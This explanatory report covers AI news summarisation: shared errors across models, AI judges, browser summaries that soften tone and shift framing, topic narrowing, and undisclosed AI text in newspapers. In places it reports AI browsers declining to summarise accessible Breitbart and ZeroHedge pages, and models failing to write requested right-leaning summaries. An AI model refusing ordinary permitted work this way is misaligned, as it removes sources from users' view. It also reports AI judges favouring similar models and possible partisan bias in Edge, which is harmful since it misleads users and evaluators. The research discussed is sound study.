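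Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers to exam questions were right. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the exam, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. After allowing for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges still favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

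The tests of AI Overviews in the previous section also used AI judges, but gave them the cited passages or pages to compare with Google's claims. That should make a judge rely less on what it learned in training, but it doesn't make different judges' errors independent. Kohli tested nine models on a very similar task, deciding whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. On 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human readers. Unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

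In each of the three pairs with the most closely correlated errors in Kohli's test, the two models came from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest error correlation, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

### Forecasts, and whether people pick up the bias

A lot of news concerns events whose outcome nobody knows yet, unlike exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability that the answer would be yes for each of 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

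The events had already happened, so the models might have read about some of them in training. Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with high confidence, and the average correlation barely changed.

Spiro concludes that the three models amount to one oracle "with noise". That probably overstates the result, because the method produces high correlations even between unrelated forecasters. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so the same outcome goes into every forecaster's error. For example, two people who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors.

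For a more realistic case, suppose yes and no outcomes are equally common. Two forecasters each give an average probability of 70% to events that happen and 30% to events that don't, and their forecasts vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 25 points. Even if one forecaster's variation is unrelated to the other's, their errors have a correlation of about 0.59. The observed correlations are higher, but they are much closer to 0.59 than to zero. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions.

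Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' bias, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Metaculus crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but it also moved towards the true outcomes. After allowing for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models.

This is weak evidence that the bias doesn't spread. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users were also much better forecasters than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models, unlike people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar story.

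The models may have learned their bias from people. Before ChatGPT launched, Metaculus users most overestimated the chance of a yes on largely the same subjects as the models (a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas). On technology, both were too high by about 25 points. The resemblance disappeared after the launch, but with only 60 later questions, chance could explain the change. If models inherit common human biases, readers will find those errors especially hard to notice, because the chatbot's answer will match what they already expected.

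### The problem of difficult questions

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that much of this apparent similarity depends on how much agreement researchers expect from models that err independently. Two of the three also worked on the earlier research, Garg as one of Kim's co-authors and Raghavan by proving the monoculture theorem with Kleinberg.

A baseline that uses only accuracy treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose an exam has 50 easy questions, which each of two models gets right 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each gets right 30% of the time. Each model is wrong on 40% of questions overall, so the baseline predicts that both will be wrong on 16 of the 100. But both will be wrong on about 25, even if their errors are independent on any given question.

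Jo and colleagues' first experiment reanalysed data from both of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question:

Probability that the model is right = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here d is higher for easier questions, a is how strongly the result depends on ability, and Φ converts the total into a probability. The researchers subtracted this probability from the actual result and checked whether the remainders were correlated between models. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method could also account for a wrong option that nearly every model tends to choose.

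When the analysis treated all questions as equally difficult, the models looked at least as similar as in the earlier studies. Letting difficulty vary between questions sharply reduced most of the excess agreement, and some pairs of models went from strongly positive correlations to slightly negative ones.

The method estimates a story's difficulty from the models' own results, so a finding that the models are nearly independent depends on which models are included. If they are all very similar, the method can attribute their shared mistakes to difficult stories and fail to detect the similarity. Suppose an analysis covers only three versions of one chatbot, and all three misreport the council vote. The method will rate the story as hard. If we add ten other models that got the vote right, it will rate the story as easy, and the analysis will show that three related models made the same mistake.

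In the second experiment, Jo and colleagues started with only OpenAI's models from HELM and found almost no excess correlation between them. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models. They then trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these used the same technique, and they also looked unrelated until the researchers added models that worked differently.

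The two experiments do not settle the question for HELM. Its models may err independently once we account for question difficulty, or they may be too similar for the method to tell. The Hugging Face results are clearer. The models formed two groups that matched who had built them and how, and differences in accuracy or subject knowledge did not explain the grouping. Jo and colleagues conclude that this leaderboard contains some monoculture.

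Any pattern of agreement between models will provably look like independence if the baseline includes enough hidden features. Researchers therefore have to decide, before they look at the data, which sources of agreement to count as normal.

Kohli avoided part of the problem by measuring difficulty without the models, using how much the human readers disagreed about each sentence pair. The nine models' majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than expected if their errors were independent. Human disagreement explained only about 7% of that shortfall, or 14% with finer categories. But a sentence that confuses models may be clear to people, so this measure could miss some kinds of difficulty.

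In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used other models' wrong answers to set a baseline for each question. They measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a file-compression program could shorten two models' answers together. Pairs that wrote more differently shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten exams. Question difficulty alone can't easily explain this, since all the pairs faced the same questions.

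A reader who checks ChatGPT's account of the vote against Gemini's won't catch an error they share, whether it came from confusing council minutes or from the models themselves. The cause matters more when we compare chatbots with newspapers. Confusing minutes may mislead reporters too, so the town could have had the same error without AI. A mistake that only language models tend to make would be a new risk.

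Different AI models probably share some mistakes but not all, as Gorecki and Hardt (2025) conclude in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, which compares 50 models on six prediction tasks. They found that the models were similar, but a person rarely got a bad result from every one. Even rewording the instructions to a single model produced some variety in its results.

### Why models might agree

Overlapping training text is the best-tested explanation for why different models make the same mistakes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that prediction systems failed the same people more consistently when they shared training data. These systems were much simpler than chatbots, and the results were less clear when systems shared a large general-purpose model.

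Cohen and colleagues show mathematically how a gap in shared training data can lead different models to make the same mistakes. If the data happens to contain no examples from some small group, none of the models can learn about that group from it, and all of them may fail on it. In news, the missing examples might concern an unusual local voting procedure. Outdated text could have a similar effect, and may have done so when three chatbots named Francis as the current pope.

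Models may also share mistakes because developers sometimes train one model on text that another wrote. This might explain pairs as close as text-unicorn and Palmyra, but so might some other undisclosed connection. None of the studies described here isolates this cause.

After initial training, companies usually adjust their models using people's judgements of which answers are better. If those judgements are similar, the models may develop similar habits. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and shared errors was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. That fits this explanation, but they compared existing models rather than running an experiment. Their preliminary results also suggest that a different architecture may not be enough to make a model's errors different.

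The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* describes similar behaviour in open-ended writing. Researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. The researchers suggested shared data, AI-written training text and similar preference training as possible reasons, but tested none of them.

For news, the most important cause of shared errors may be that different products retrieve the same articles and repeat their mistakes. The exams and forecasts could not measure this, because the models had no search engine. But a model given an accurate article has less need to rely on its memory, so errors from training may matter less in summaries than in exams.

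### From exams to news

Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, judgements about short statements, and forecasts. No published study appears to have measured how often different summarisers make the same error about the same news story.

The format of a test can change the result considerably, partly because multiple choice offers so few wrong answers. Another possible reason is that models prefer certain answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) traced part of the pattern in 24 models' errors to this preference, though this finding depended mainly on one small model.

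Multiple choice can also hide shared failures, because at least one model will usually pick the right option, if only by luck. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared two versions of the same difficult science questions. There were some questions that every model got wrong when the models had to write their own answers, but almost none when they could choose from a list.

Studies of free-form answers still find shared errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated numerical quantities. Across four analyses, the errors in two estimates had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 when both came from the same model, and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. Asking a second model was therefore a better check than asking the first one again, but the two models' errors were far from independent. Mistakes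 in the answer key explained little of the correlation.

Different models can even invent the same thing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined model-written code that referred to software components that don't exist. For one type of component, 55% of the invented names came from more than one model. For the other type, 25% did, and the names depended more on the particular task. Invented quotations in news summaries may be closer to the second type, because they depend on the details of one story.

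*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports the test closest to journalism. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM were given a reporting task based on 300 documents about TikTok's legal disputes in the United States. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they described a source in a way its text didn't support, or turned someone's opinion into a general statement. About 40% of the outputs from ChatGPT and from Gemini contained at least one unsupported statement, compared with 13% for NotebookLM.

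NotebookLM runs on Gemini models, so how a company builds a product around a model can apparently make a large difference. A reader might gain more from a tool that stays close to its documents than from a different brand of general chatbot. Similar types of error in different tools don't prove that the tools misreport the same facts, since two chatbots could each present different people's opinions as fact.

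Models may resemble each other more in what they emphasise than in what they get wrong. In *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (2025), every model tended to focus on different events from those human summarisers chose from the same articles. If the models all chose the same events, a reader could compare several accurate summaries and still miss what a journalist would consider the main point.

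## How summarising changes tone and emphasis

A summary can get every fact right and still change what readers take from a story. Suppose a newspaper's article on the council vote says that keeping the maternity ward open until the March review will cost £400,000, that the ward delivers fewer than one baby a day, and that the next nearest ward is 40 minutes away. Two summarisers might condense it like this:

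- "Mothers will not face a 40-minute journey to give birth this winter, after councillors voted to keep the local maternity ward open until a review in March."
- "The council will spend £400,000 to keep open a maternity ward that delivers fewer than one baby a day, with a review in March."

Both are accurate. The first presents distance as the problem and the vote as a relief, while the second presents cost as the problem and may make the reader wonder whether the vote was a mistake. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) uses the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing, in which a frame defines a problem, identifies its causes, passes moral judgement and proposes a remedy. A single sentence can do much of this through what it puts first.

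### Why a shared frame is harder to catch than a shared mistake

If a summariser wrongly writes that the ward will close in March, anyone who was at the meeting can point out the error. The hospital may dislike the summary about cost, but it has no error to report because every sentence is true, and an AI judge that checks each claim against the article will pass it. A reader could notice the emphasis by comparing the summary with an account that has a different emphasis, but people who all use the same summariser may never see one.

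A frame is also harder to correct than a wrong date, because people can reasonably disagree about which facts belong in the first sentence. A company that switched from the summary about cost to the one about distance would still give all its readers the same frame. When twenty newspapers cover the vote, no editor has to find the one right emphasis, because readers can buy a paper that chose another.

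A shared frame is usually visible only across many summaries. Opening one summary with the cost is an ordinary editorial choice, so only someone who has collected a hundred summaries of stories about public services can see that a model opens with the cost in 95 of them.

Accounts of the vote can differ in wording, topics, sources and viewpoint, meaning what they treat as the problem and whom they hold responsible. A summariser can change one of these without changing the others. For example, ten rewrites of the same agency report differ in wording but have only one source.

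### An audit of three browsers

The most detailed evidence on tone comes from Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They sampled 1,000 political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025 from each of 15 American outlets, five on the left, five in the centre and five on the right. In February and March 2026 they opened every article in Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, and used each browser's built-in summary function. All three produced a usable summary for 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

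This is close to condensing a single article that the reader has already opened, a task that the studies of chatbots and AI Overviews left out. A language model, GPT-5.5, compared each sentence of the summaries with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences (88.3%), followed by Comet (83.4%) and Chrome (76.6%). Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics.

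Xia and colleagues conclude that browser summaries are more accurate than earlier audits of chatbots suggested. Part of the difference arises because they counted sentences, whereas the EBU and BBC counted whole answers. Every sentence was fully supported in only 42% of Comet's summaries, 25% of Edge's and 12% of Chrome's.

Most of the faults were small, though. The researchers read 880 sentences from 90 summaries themselves and found 163 without full support. In 19 of these the browser had added correct background, and in another 19 it had used text from elsewhere on the page. Once it had corrected a book title that the article got wrong. Nine sentences, about 1% of the total, contained invented information, but each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten was affected.

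The most common fault was misattribution, in 51 of the 163 sentences. It often happened when a browser merged two people's statements. In one article, a rights advocate predicted that about 200 immigration agents would start sweeps in Chicago before dawn, while local officials said only that they expected raids. The summary attributed the whole prediction to both. Merging statements like this makes sources appear to agree when they said different things, so readers can see fewer differences even within a single story.

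### How often the browsers softened the news

Another model, GPT-5.2, graded the articles and summaries for ideological slant, stance towards each main party, anger and fear. A smaller program, trained on news posts, graded them for negative language.

| What the article expressed | Articles | Softened, average | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning slant | 2,919 | 28.3% | 34% | 30% | 21% |
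| Right-leaning slant | 2,477 | 33.3% | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Support for Democrats | 752 | 34.9% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Hostility to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Support for Republicans | 835 | 41.2% | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Hostility to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% | 24% | 24% | 20% |
| Negative language | 6,759 | 34.8% | 36% | 37% | 31% |
| Anger | 8,198 | 56.1% | 73% | 53% | 42% |
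| Fear | 10,693 | 21.2% | 27% | 20% | 17% |

The browsers seldom added slant or emotion to articles that had none. They kept 94.7% of ideologically neutral articles neutral, so about 5.3% picked up a slant. Xia and colleagues give 2.6%, which appears to be the average of the leftward and rightward shifts, not their sum. Over 95% of articles with no stance on a party stayed that way. The browsers introduced anger into 2.3% of articles without it, negative language into 8.8% and fear into 11.7%.

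These rates can make the overall change look larger than it was, because there were many more neutral articles than slanted ones. Comet softened 19% of the 2,477 right-leaning articles, but it gave a right-leaning slant to almost as many others, so it still produced 2,469 right-leaning summaries. Edge did reduce the total number of slanted items, especially right-leaning ones, which fell from 2,477 to 1,292, while left-leaning ones fell from 2,919 to 2,182.

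Anger was clearly less common in all three browsers' summaries than in the articles. GPT-5.2 detected it in 60% of articles, but in only 41% of Comet's summaries, 33% of Chrome's and 20% of Edge's.

The results for fear were different, because shortening an article can create a fearful frame. Summaries often stated a threat or criticism in the first line and dropped the context that had made it milder. One article opened by saying that a fire was under control, then described how it had started. The summaries reversed that order, and GPT-5.2 graded them as more fearful. For stories about immigration, crime and the Middle East, the browsers introduced fear at slightly higher rates than they reduced it, though the differences could be due to chance.

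### Why articles favouring Republicans lost more

All three browsers softened support for Republicans much more often than hostility to them. To find out why, Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries. They suggest two reasons. First, articles usually express support through flattering emphasis and one-sided quotation, which are easily lost in a summary, whereas criticism is often the substance of the story. Second, criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article that mainly praised Republicans, so a summary could leave it out, while articles critical of Republicans tended to be about little else.

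The first reason isn't enough by itself, because it should apply to both parties, but the browsers softened support for Democrats and hostility to them about equally. The second reason helps explain the difference, and together they fit the results reasonably well, though 20 articles is a small sample.

Neither reason explains why Edge softened 53% of articles favouring Republicans but 37% of those favouring Democrats. For example, Comet wrote that one article "argues" that blaming Donald Trump was misleading, while Edge wrote that it "discusses" whether he was responsible. Edge also usually introduced its summaries as "clear, concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of articles favouring Republicans and 1.9% of those favouring Democrats. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may be biased here, though a reader could hardly have noticed this from one summary.

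The direction also varied by subject. Neutral articles about gender and diversity policy moved left more often than right (14% and 3%), as did those about immigration (10% and 2%). On the Middle East, the browsers softened 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. An overall average can therefore look balanced while readers of a particular subject get summaries that consistently lean one way.

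The slant of summaries also varied with the outlet, and summarising sometimes made outlets sound more different from one another. Neutral articles from right-leaning outlets received right-leaning summaries 9% of the time and left-leaning ones 1% of the time. Those from left-leaning outlets received left-leaning summaries 6% of the time and almost no right-leaning ones. The browsers may have responded to the outlet's name, or the articles may have contained hints of slant too faint for the grader to detect.

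These results don't include Breitbart and ZeroHedge. Xia and colleagues had planned to cover both, but the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages, although the articles were accessible. A reader using a browser can still open the article, but in a chatbot, where the product picks the articles, a refusal like this would remove the outlet from view. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, point out that the way chatbots select outlets is less transparent than the way traditional search engines do.

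### How far to trust an AI grader

Models graded the 41,331 summaries because there were too many to grade by hand, so these findings depend on how well the models did it. The accuracy grading was checked thoroughly, and GPT-5.5 agreed with human verdicts on 94% of the 880 sentences. For tone, the researchers compared the graders with a human annotator on 25 articles and their 75 summaries. Agreement was 80% on slant, 92% on stance towards Democrats, 82% on stance towards Republicans, 80% on anger and 74% on fear. Two human annotators agreed with each other on slant only 79% of the time, so the model agreed with a person about as often as another person would. But 100 texts about 25 stories are too few to show whether the grader errs more on one side's articles than the other's.

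The length of the texts may matter more. A summary is much shorter than its article, so it has less room for an angry phrase. A dull extract of the same length might also score as calmer, and Xia and colleagues did not compare the browsers' summaries with ones written by people. The browsers softened anger, fear and party stance more often in longer articles, which fits this explanation. Article length made no clear difference for ideological slant or negative language.

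Models may also tend to label slanted news as neutral. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker et al., 2026) tested how well nine models could label 12,000 news articles, split equally between left, centre and right. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the existing labels 48% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. All the commercial models chose "centre" too often, although the existing labels are crude, so some mismatches may not be mistakes. A model grader that overuses "centre" would miss mild slant in both articles and summaries, which could make the audit's figures too high or too low.

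The scores for Edge's summaries are also in doubt, because OpenAI made both graders, and Copilot originally ran on OpenAI's models. If it still did, the graders may have favoured Edge, as AI judges often favour models like themselves. Given the human check, this bias probably doesn't explain much of Edge's lead in accuracy, but the check was too small to rule out an effect on tone.

### Whether a neutral tone is a gain

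Xia and colleagues describe both benefits and drawbacks. Partisan news increases hostility between supporters of different parties, and constant negativity drives some people away from news. A calmer summary may keep them reading. Telegraph copy may have had a similar calming effect in the nineteenth century by removing some of the partisanship from campaign reports. The browsers also made 80% of unclear articles clearer and removed most of the clickbait, though few articles were unclear or clickbait to begin with. But they made 78% of the most engaging articles less engaging.

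A summariser can remove some differences in tone between outlets without depriving anyone of a viewpoint. One such difference is how often their headlines use suspense, threats or combinations of manipulative devices. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) classified 63,926 Chinese headlines by how strongly they framed the news. The two most intense categories, which cover these devices, included 17.2% of the headlines from Jingchu Net and 6.8% of those from Xinhua.

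Softer framing can also make people more willing to hear the other side. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested this with headlines from liberal news media. In the first experiment, 179 Republicans read ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, some of which a model had edited to replace emotive words with milder ones. The edits had no effect on trust or on willingness to consider the argument. In a second experiment, the model changed how the headlines framed the issue. Conservatives then found them more trustworthy and complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against the change.

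The same result shows that the gain may involve changing the writer's argument. Readers did not respond to milder words, only to a change of frame, and the frame is part of the argument. Feroz and Kunst also had six models play the part of the readers, and all six wrongly predicted that milder words would work. A model's judgement that a text has become fairer is therefore poor evidence that people will find it fairer.

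Softening is hardest to defend when the anger is justified. Suppose an inquiry finds that hospital managers hid the deaths of newborn babies, and a newspaper calls it a scandal. A summary that says the inquiry "raised concerns about reporting procedures" leaves readers less aware of how serious the findings are. Yet it would count as a success on the audit's anger score, and so would a calmer summary of an angry column about bin collections.

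Readers can also use tone to spot a writer's sympathies. If a summary drops the loaded words but keeps the one-sided choice of facts, the slant remains and is harder to see. A label saying that AI wrote the text may not restore readers' caution. In an experiment by Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (*When AI Rewrites the News*, 2026), telling readers that AI was involved made the stories seem slightly more trustworthy.

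*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of research, argues that models drift towards the norms of English-speaking, richer populations because those norms dominate the text they learn from. The middle they drift towards is therefore not necessarily neutral.

Whether softening does harm probably depends on what the summary removes. Cutting the word "outrageous" mostly affects wording. Changing "argues" to "discusses", as Edge did, hides the article's conclusion and so removes a difference in viewpoint. Companies have some control over what their summaries keep. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, treat an author's moral framing as content that a summary should keep. They gave models a list of the article's morally charged words and asked them to preserve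 as many as possible. The summaries kept more of the framing and were no worse overall.

### Whether the summaries become more alike

The audit can't settle this, because Xia and colleagues compared each summary only with its own article. Suppose a left-leaning and a right-leaning newspaper both cover the council vote, and a browser summarises both articles neutrally. The summaries' slant scores would match, but one may be about childbirth and the other about council tax. Two neutral articles could also produce nearly identical summaries without a change in their slant scores.

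The published totals allow a rough check of slant alone. On the audit's scale from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), the articles' scores have a standard deviation of 0.66, compared with 0.64 for the summaries in Comet, 0.58 in Chrome and 0.51 in Edge. The spread of slant narrowed in all three browsers, though barely in Comet. But these scores come from thousands of different stories. A more direct test would check whether summaries of different outlets' articles about the same event are more alike than the articles themselves. Xia and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could try this.

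Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *Autonomous AI imitators increase diversity in homogeneous information ecosystems*, compared accounts of the same events, though they studied rewriting instead of summarising. They grouped 104,761 articles that Danish outlets published online in 2022 into 9,267 news events. They then replaced 10% to 50% of the articles with versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In some simulations the model rewrote one randomly chosen article about the event in another outlet's style. In others it combined two articles. A program scored how similar the articles about each event were.

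The researchers ran every simulation twice, once with all the articles and once without those that relied on Ritzau, the Danish national news agency. With the agency copy included, many outlets were printing much the same text, and AI rewriting always made the coverage more varied. Without it, the coverage was more varied to begin with. Rewriting single articles then made it more alike, increasingly so as the share of AI articles grew, while combining two articles made it more varied.

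Pairs of AI versions were also mostly moderately similar, while pairs of articles by people were often either nearly identical or very different. Johansen and Baumann compare this effect to gravity, with the model pulling articles towards its usual style. This brings scattered originals closer together, but if the originals are all copies of one agency report, it moves some of them apart.

The added variety may be mostly in wording, since GPT-4o was instructed to make its version different from the original while keeping the facts. Such a version would repeat any mistake in Ritzau's report, as a journalist's rewrite of agency copy would. The similarity score also doesn't distinguish a new perspective from an invented detail, and the researchers did not check for inventions. The AI articles named fewer people and organisations and contained fewer numbers, so readers might find fewer sources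 in them.

Johansen and Baumann also found that the AI articles were more emotionally charged than the originals. The browsers' summaries were less charged than their sources. But GPT-4o was imitating particular outlets' styles, while the browsers were writing plain summaries, so the browsers' calm tone may come as much from the task as from the model.

### Frames in very short summaries

What comes first matters more in a shorter text. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 models. Three OpenAI models judged whether each summary framed the story, meaning that it imposed a particular interpretation. For a story about undeclared meat in South African burgers and sausages, the BBC's summary listed the animals, while one model's summary called it "a growing scandal". Larger models often framed stories more than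 the BBC's writers did, including stories about health and science.

These findings seem to conflict with the browser audit's because the two studies measured different things. Xia and colleagues asked whether a summary was calmer than its article, and Pastorino and Moosavi asked whether it offered an interpretation that a person's summary might not. A calm sentence can still offer such an interpretation, as the one about the ward's cost does. The 27 models are now old, and a single sentence leaves little room for balance. The experts who checked 320 of the labels agreed well with the AI judges, but they found a frame in 16% of the summaries where the judges had found none.

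When several models lean the same way, their summaries frame the news the same way. Raman and colleagues tested for this on one story, Trump's false claim in a 2024 debate that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They gave five models articles from 14 outlets and asked for headlines, using 12 versions of the request. The models' headlines mostly preserved the differences in viewpoint between outlets. They largely followed the politics of the originals (the correlation was 0.76) and almost never reversed an article's slant.

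However, all five models mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did and used the word "migrant" less. An editor might defend each headline individually, because "Haitian" is more precise than "migrant". But if fourteen newsrooms took their headlines from these models, all fourteen would dwell more on the group's ethnicity without any editor having decided to. About 18.5% of the models' headlines repeated or alluded to the claim without indicating that it was false, ranging from 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 24.8% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. These results come from one story, so the patterns may not hold for others.

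Models can also produce centrist summaries when a user asks for slanted ones. Kennedy and colleagues asked models for right-leaning summaries of 1,000 articles. Gemini 3 Pro graded 83% of Grok 4's summaries as right-leaning, 61% of GPT-5's and 7% of those from the open model Qwen 3. Most of the failures were centrist. The researchers suggest that safety training makes models cautious, but did not test this. The gap between Grok and the others suggests that changing models can change the framing a reader gets.

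*When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) examined AI summaries of 20,344 articles on five divisive American issues, including abortion and gun control. The summaries tended to lean towards the Democrats. The models also converged in vocabulary, with an overlap of 55% in Democratic-leaning text and 52% in Republican-leaning text.

### Which topics models mention

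When a chatbot answers a broad question about the news, it also selects which topics to mention. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied this selection in terms of generative monoculture, in which a model's answers cover a narrower range than the text it learned from. They asked models for the best solution to climate change in 64 phrasings, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. For eight families of open models, they compared the version trained only to predict text with the version its developer had then trained to follow instructions.

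The later training narrowed the range of answers. Among the larger models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher after this training than in the basic versions. An increase of that size in the odds would raise the share of answers mentioning renewables from 20%, for example, to about 92%. Mentions of political and social change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power became rarer, although commercial models from leading companies mentioned nuclear power much more often.

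A second test, on poverty and homelessness, showed a similar narrowing. The trained models' answers more often included retraining workers and a universal basic income, and less often reforming landlordship or pensions. The answers seem to cluster around a few familiar proposals. This isn't simply a bias towards technical fixes over political ones, since a basic income would be a large economic reform.

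Some of this narrowing may be harmless. The researchers asked for a single sentence on the best or most promising approach, and a well-informed person might also say "renewable energy" nearly every time. The models also had no articles to work from, whereas a model summarising a report on landlord reform will normally mention landlord reform. The narrowing is more likely to matter when someone asks a chatbot what the council could do about homelessness. If a million people ask, they may get differently worded answers that nearly all leave out the same options.

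## How AI text enters newspapers and returns to the summariser

Suppose a reporter in another town is writing about threatened maternity wards and asks a chatbot what the council decided. The chatbot wrongly answers that the ward will close in March, and the reporter puts that in the article. A week later, a resident asks a different chatbot about the ward, and its search finds the article. The closing date now appears under a newspaper's name, with nothing to show that it came from a chatbot.

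This loop has four steps:

1. A model condenses a report and introduces an error.
2. A journalist or an automated website uses the result.
3. The new article appears under a person's or a newspaper's name.
4. A later search retrieves the article, and a chatbot or a reader takes it as confirmation.

There is direct evidence for each of the first three steps. For the fourth, researchers have found chatbots citing AI-written propaganda sites, and journalists have described AI tools giving them reposts and their own old articles. But none of these cases shows an ordinary newsroom mistake going through the whole loop, so the complete loop is an inference from parts observed separately.

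### How much newspaper text AI writes

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of AI and human writing.

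| Articles | Partly or wholly AI-generated, according to Pangram |
|---|---|
| All | 9.1% |
| In papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| In smaller papers | 9.3% |
| In papers owned by Boone Newsmedia or CherryRoad Media | Over 15% for each owner |
| In papers owned by Hearst or Nash Holdings | Under 1% for each owner |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |

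Circulation figures were available for only about half of the articles, and most dated from 2019. AI use was highest in weather reports, also high in science, technology and health, and lower in stories about crime and war. Much of the AI-written weather text may be harmless, since software can fill in a forecast from official data.

Readers would rarely have known that AI had been involved. Russell and colleagues looked at 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI.

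The researchers also checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles for hallucinations, meaning claims that were false or unfaithful to their sources. Hallucinations appeared in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones, a ratio of 8.2. With samples this small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 20. The check left out articles of mixed authorship, which are 43% of those that Pangram flagged. Some of the gap may come from differences in editing, because the small papers that use the most AI probably have fewer editors to catch mistakes of any kind.

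At these rates, most articles with a hallucinated claim would still be human-written. Out of 1,000 articles, about 909 would be human-written, 45 of them with such a claim, and about 52 would be wholly AI-generated, 21 of them with such a claim. But the human mistakes come from many people, whereas the AI-written articles may come from a handful of models.

AI text makes newspapers share more errors when they use it for the same stories. Suppose two papers each take one story in ten from the same summariser, which gives both the same text, and report the rest independently. The summariser and the papers' own reporting are each wrong 5% of the time. If each paper chooses its AI stories separately, the correlation between their errors is only 0.01. When one paper has a story wrong, the chance that the other does too is about 6%, compared with the usual 5%. If a common owner uses the summariser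 for the same stories in both papers, the correlation rises to 0.1 and the chance to 14.5%.

The concentration of AI text among certain owners is therefore more worrying than the 9% average. Advance Publications, for example, often shares articles among its newspapers, and Pangram flagged 81% of the company's weather reports.

### What a detector can see

False alarms explain very little of the 9.1%. When Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, it flagged five. At that rate it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 articles in the audit, but it flagged 17,059.

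Bradley Emi and Max Spero co-wrote both the audit and the technical report on Pangram, so an outside comparison is useful. In a sample of 1,000 articles, GPTZero, a rival detector, gave the same label to 98% of those Pangram labelled human-written, but to only 78% of those it labelled AI-generated. If those rates held throughout, GPTZero would also flag roughly 9% of all the articles, though not exactly the same ones. The total is therefore more reliable than the label on any single article.

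A detector also can't show how the AI was used. A reporter may have asked it to tidy the grammar of an accurate article, or to write all of it from a press release. Articles written by journalists can also quote AI text. Pangram labelled a Calexico Chronicle story about a school grant as human-written, although it contained an apparently AI-generated quotation that someone had probably sent to the reporter.

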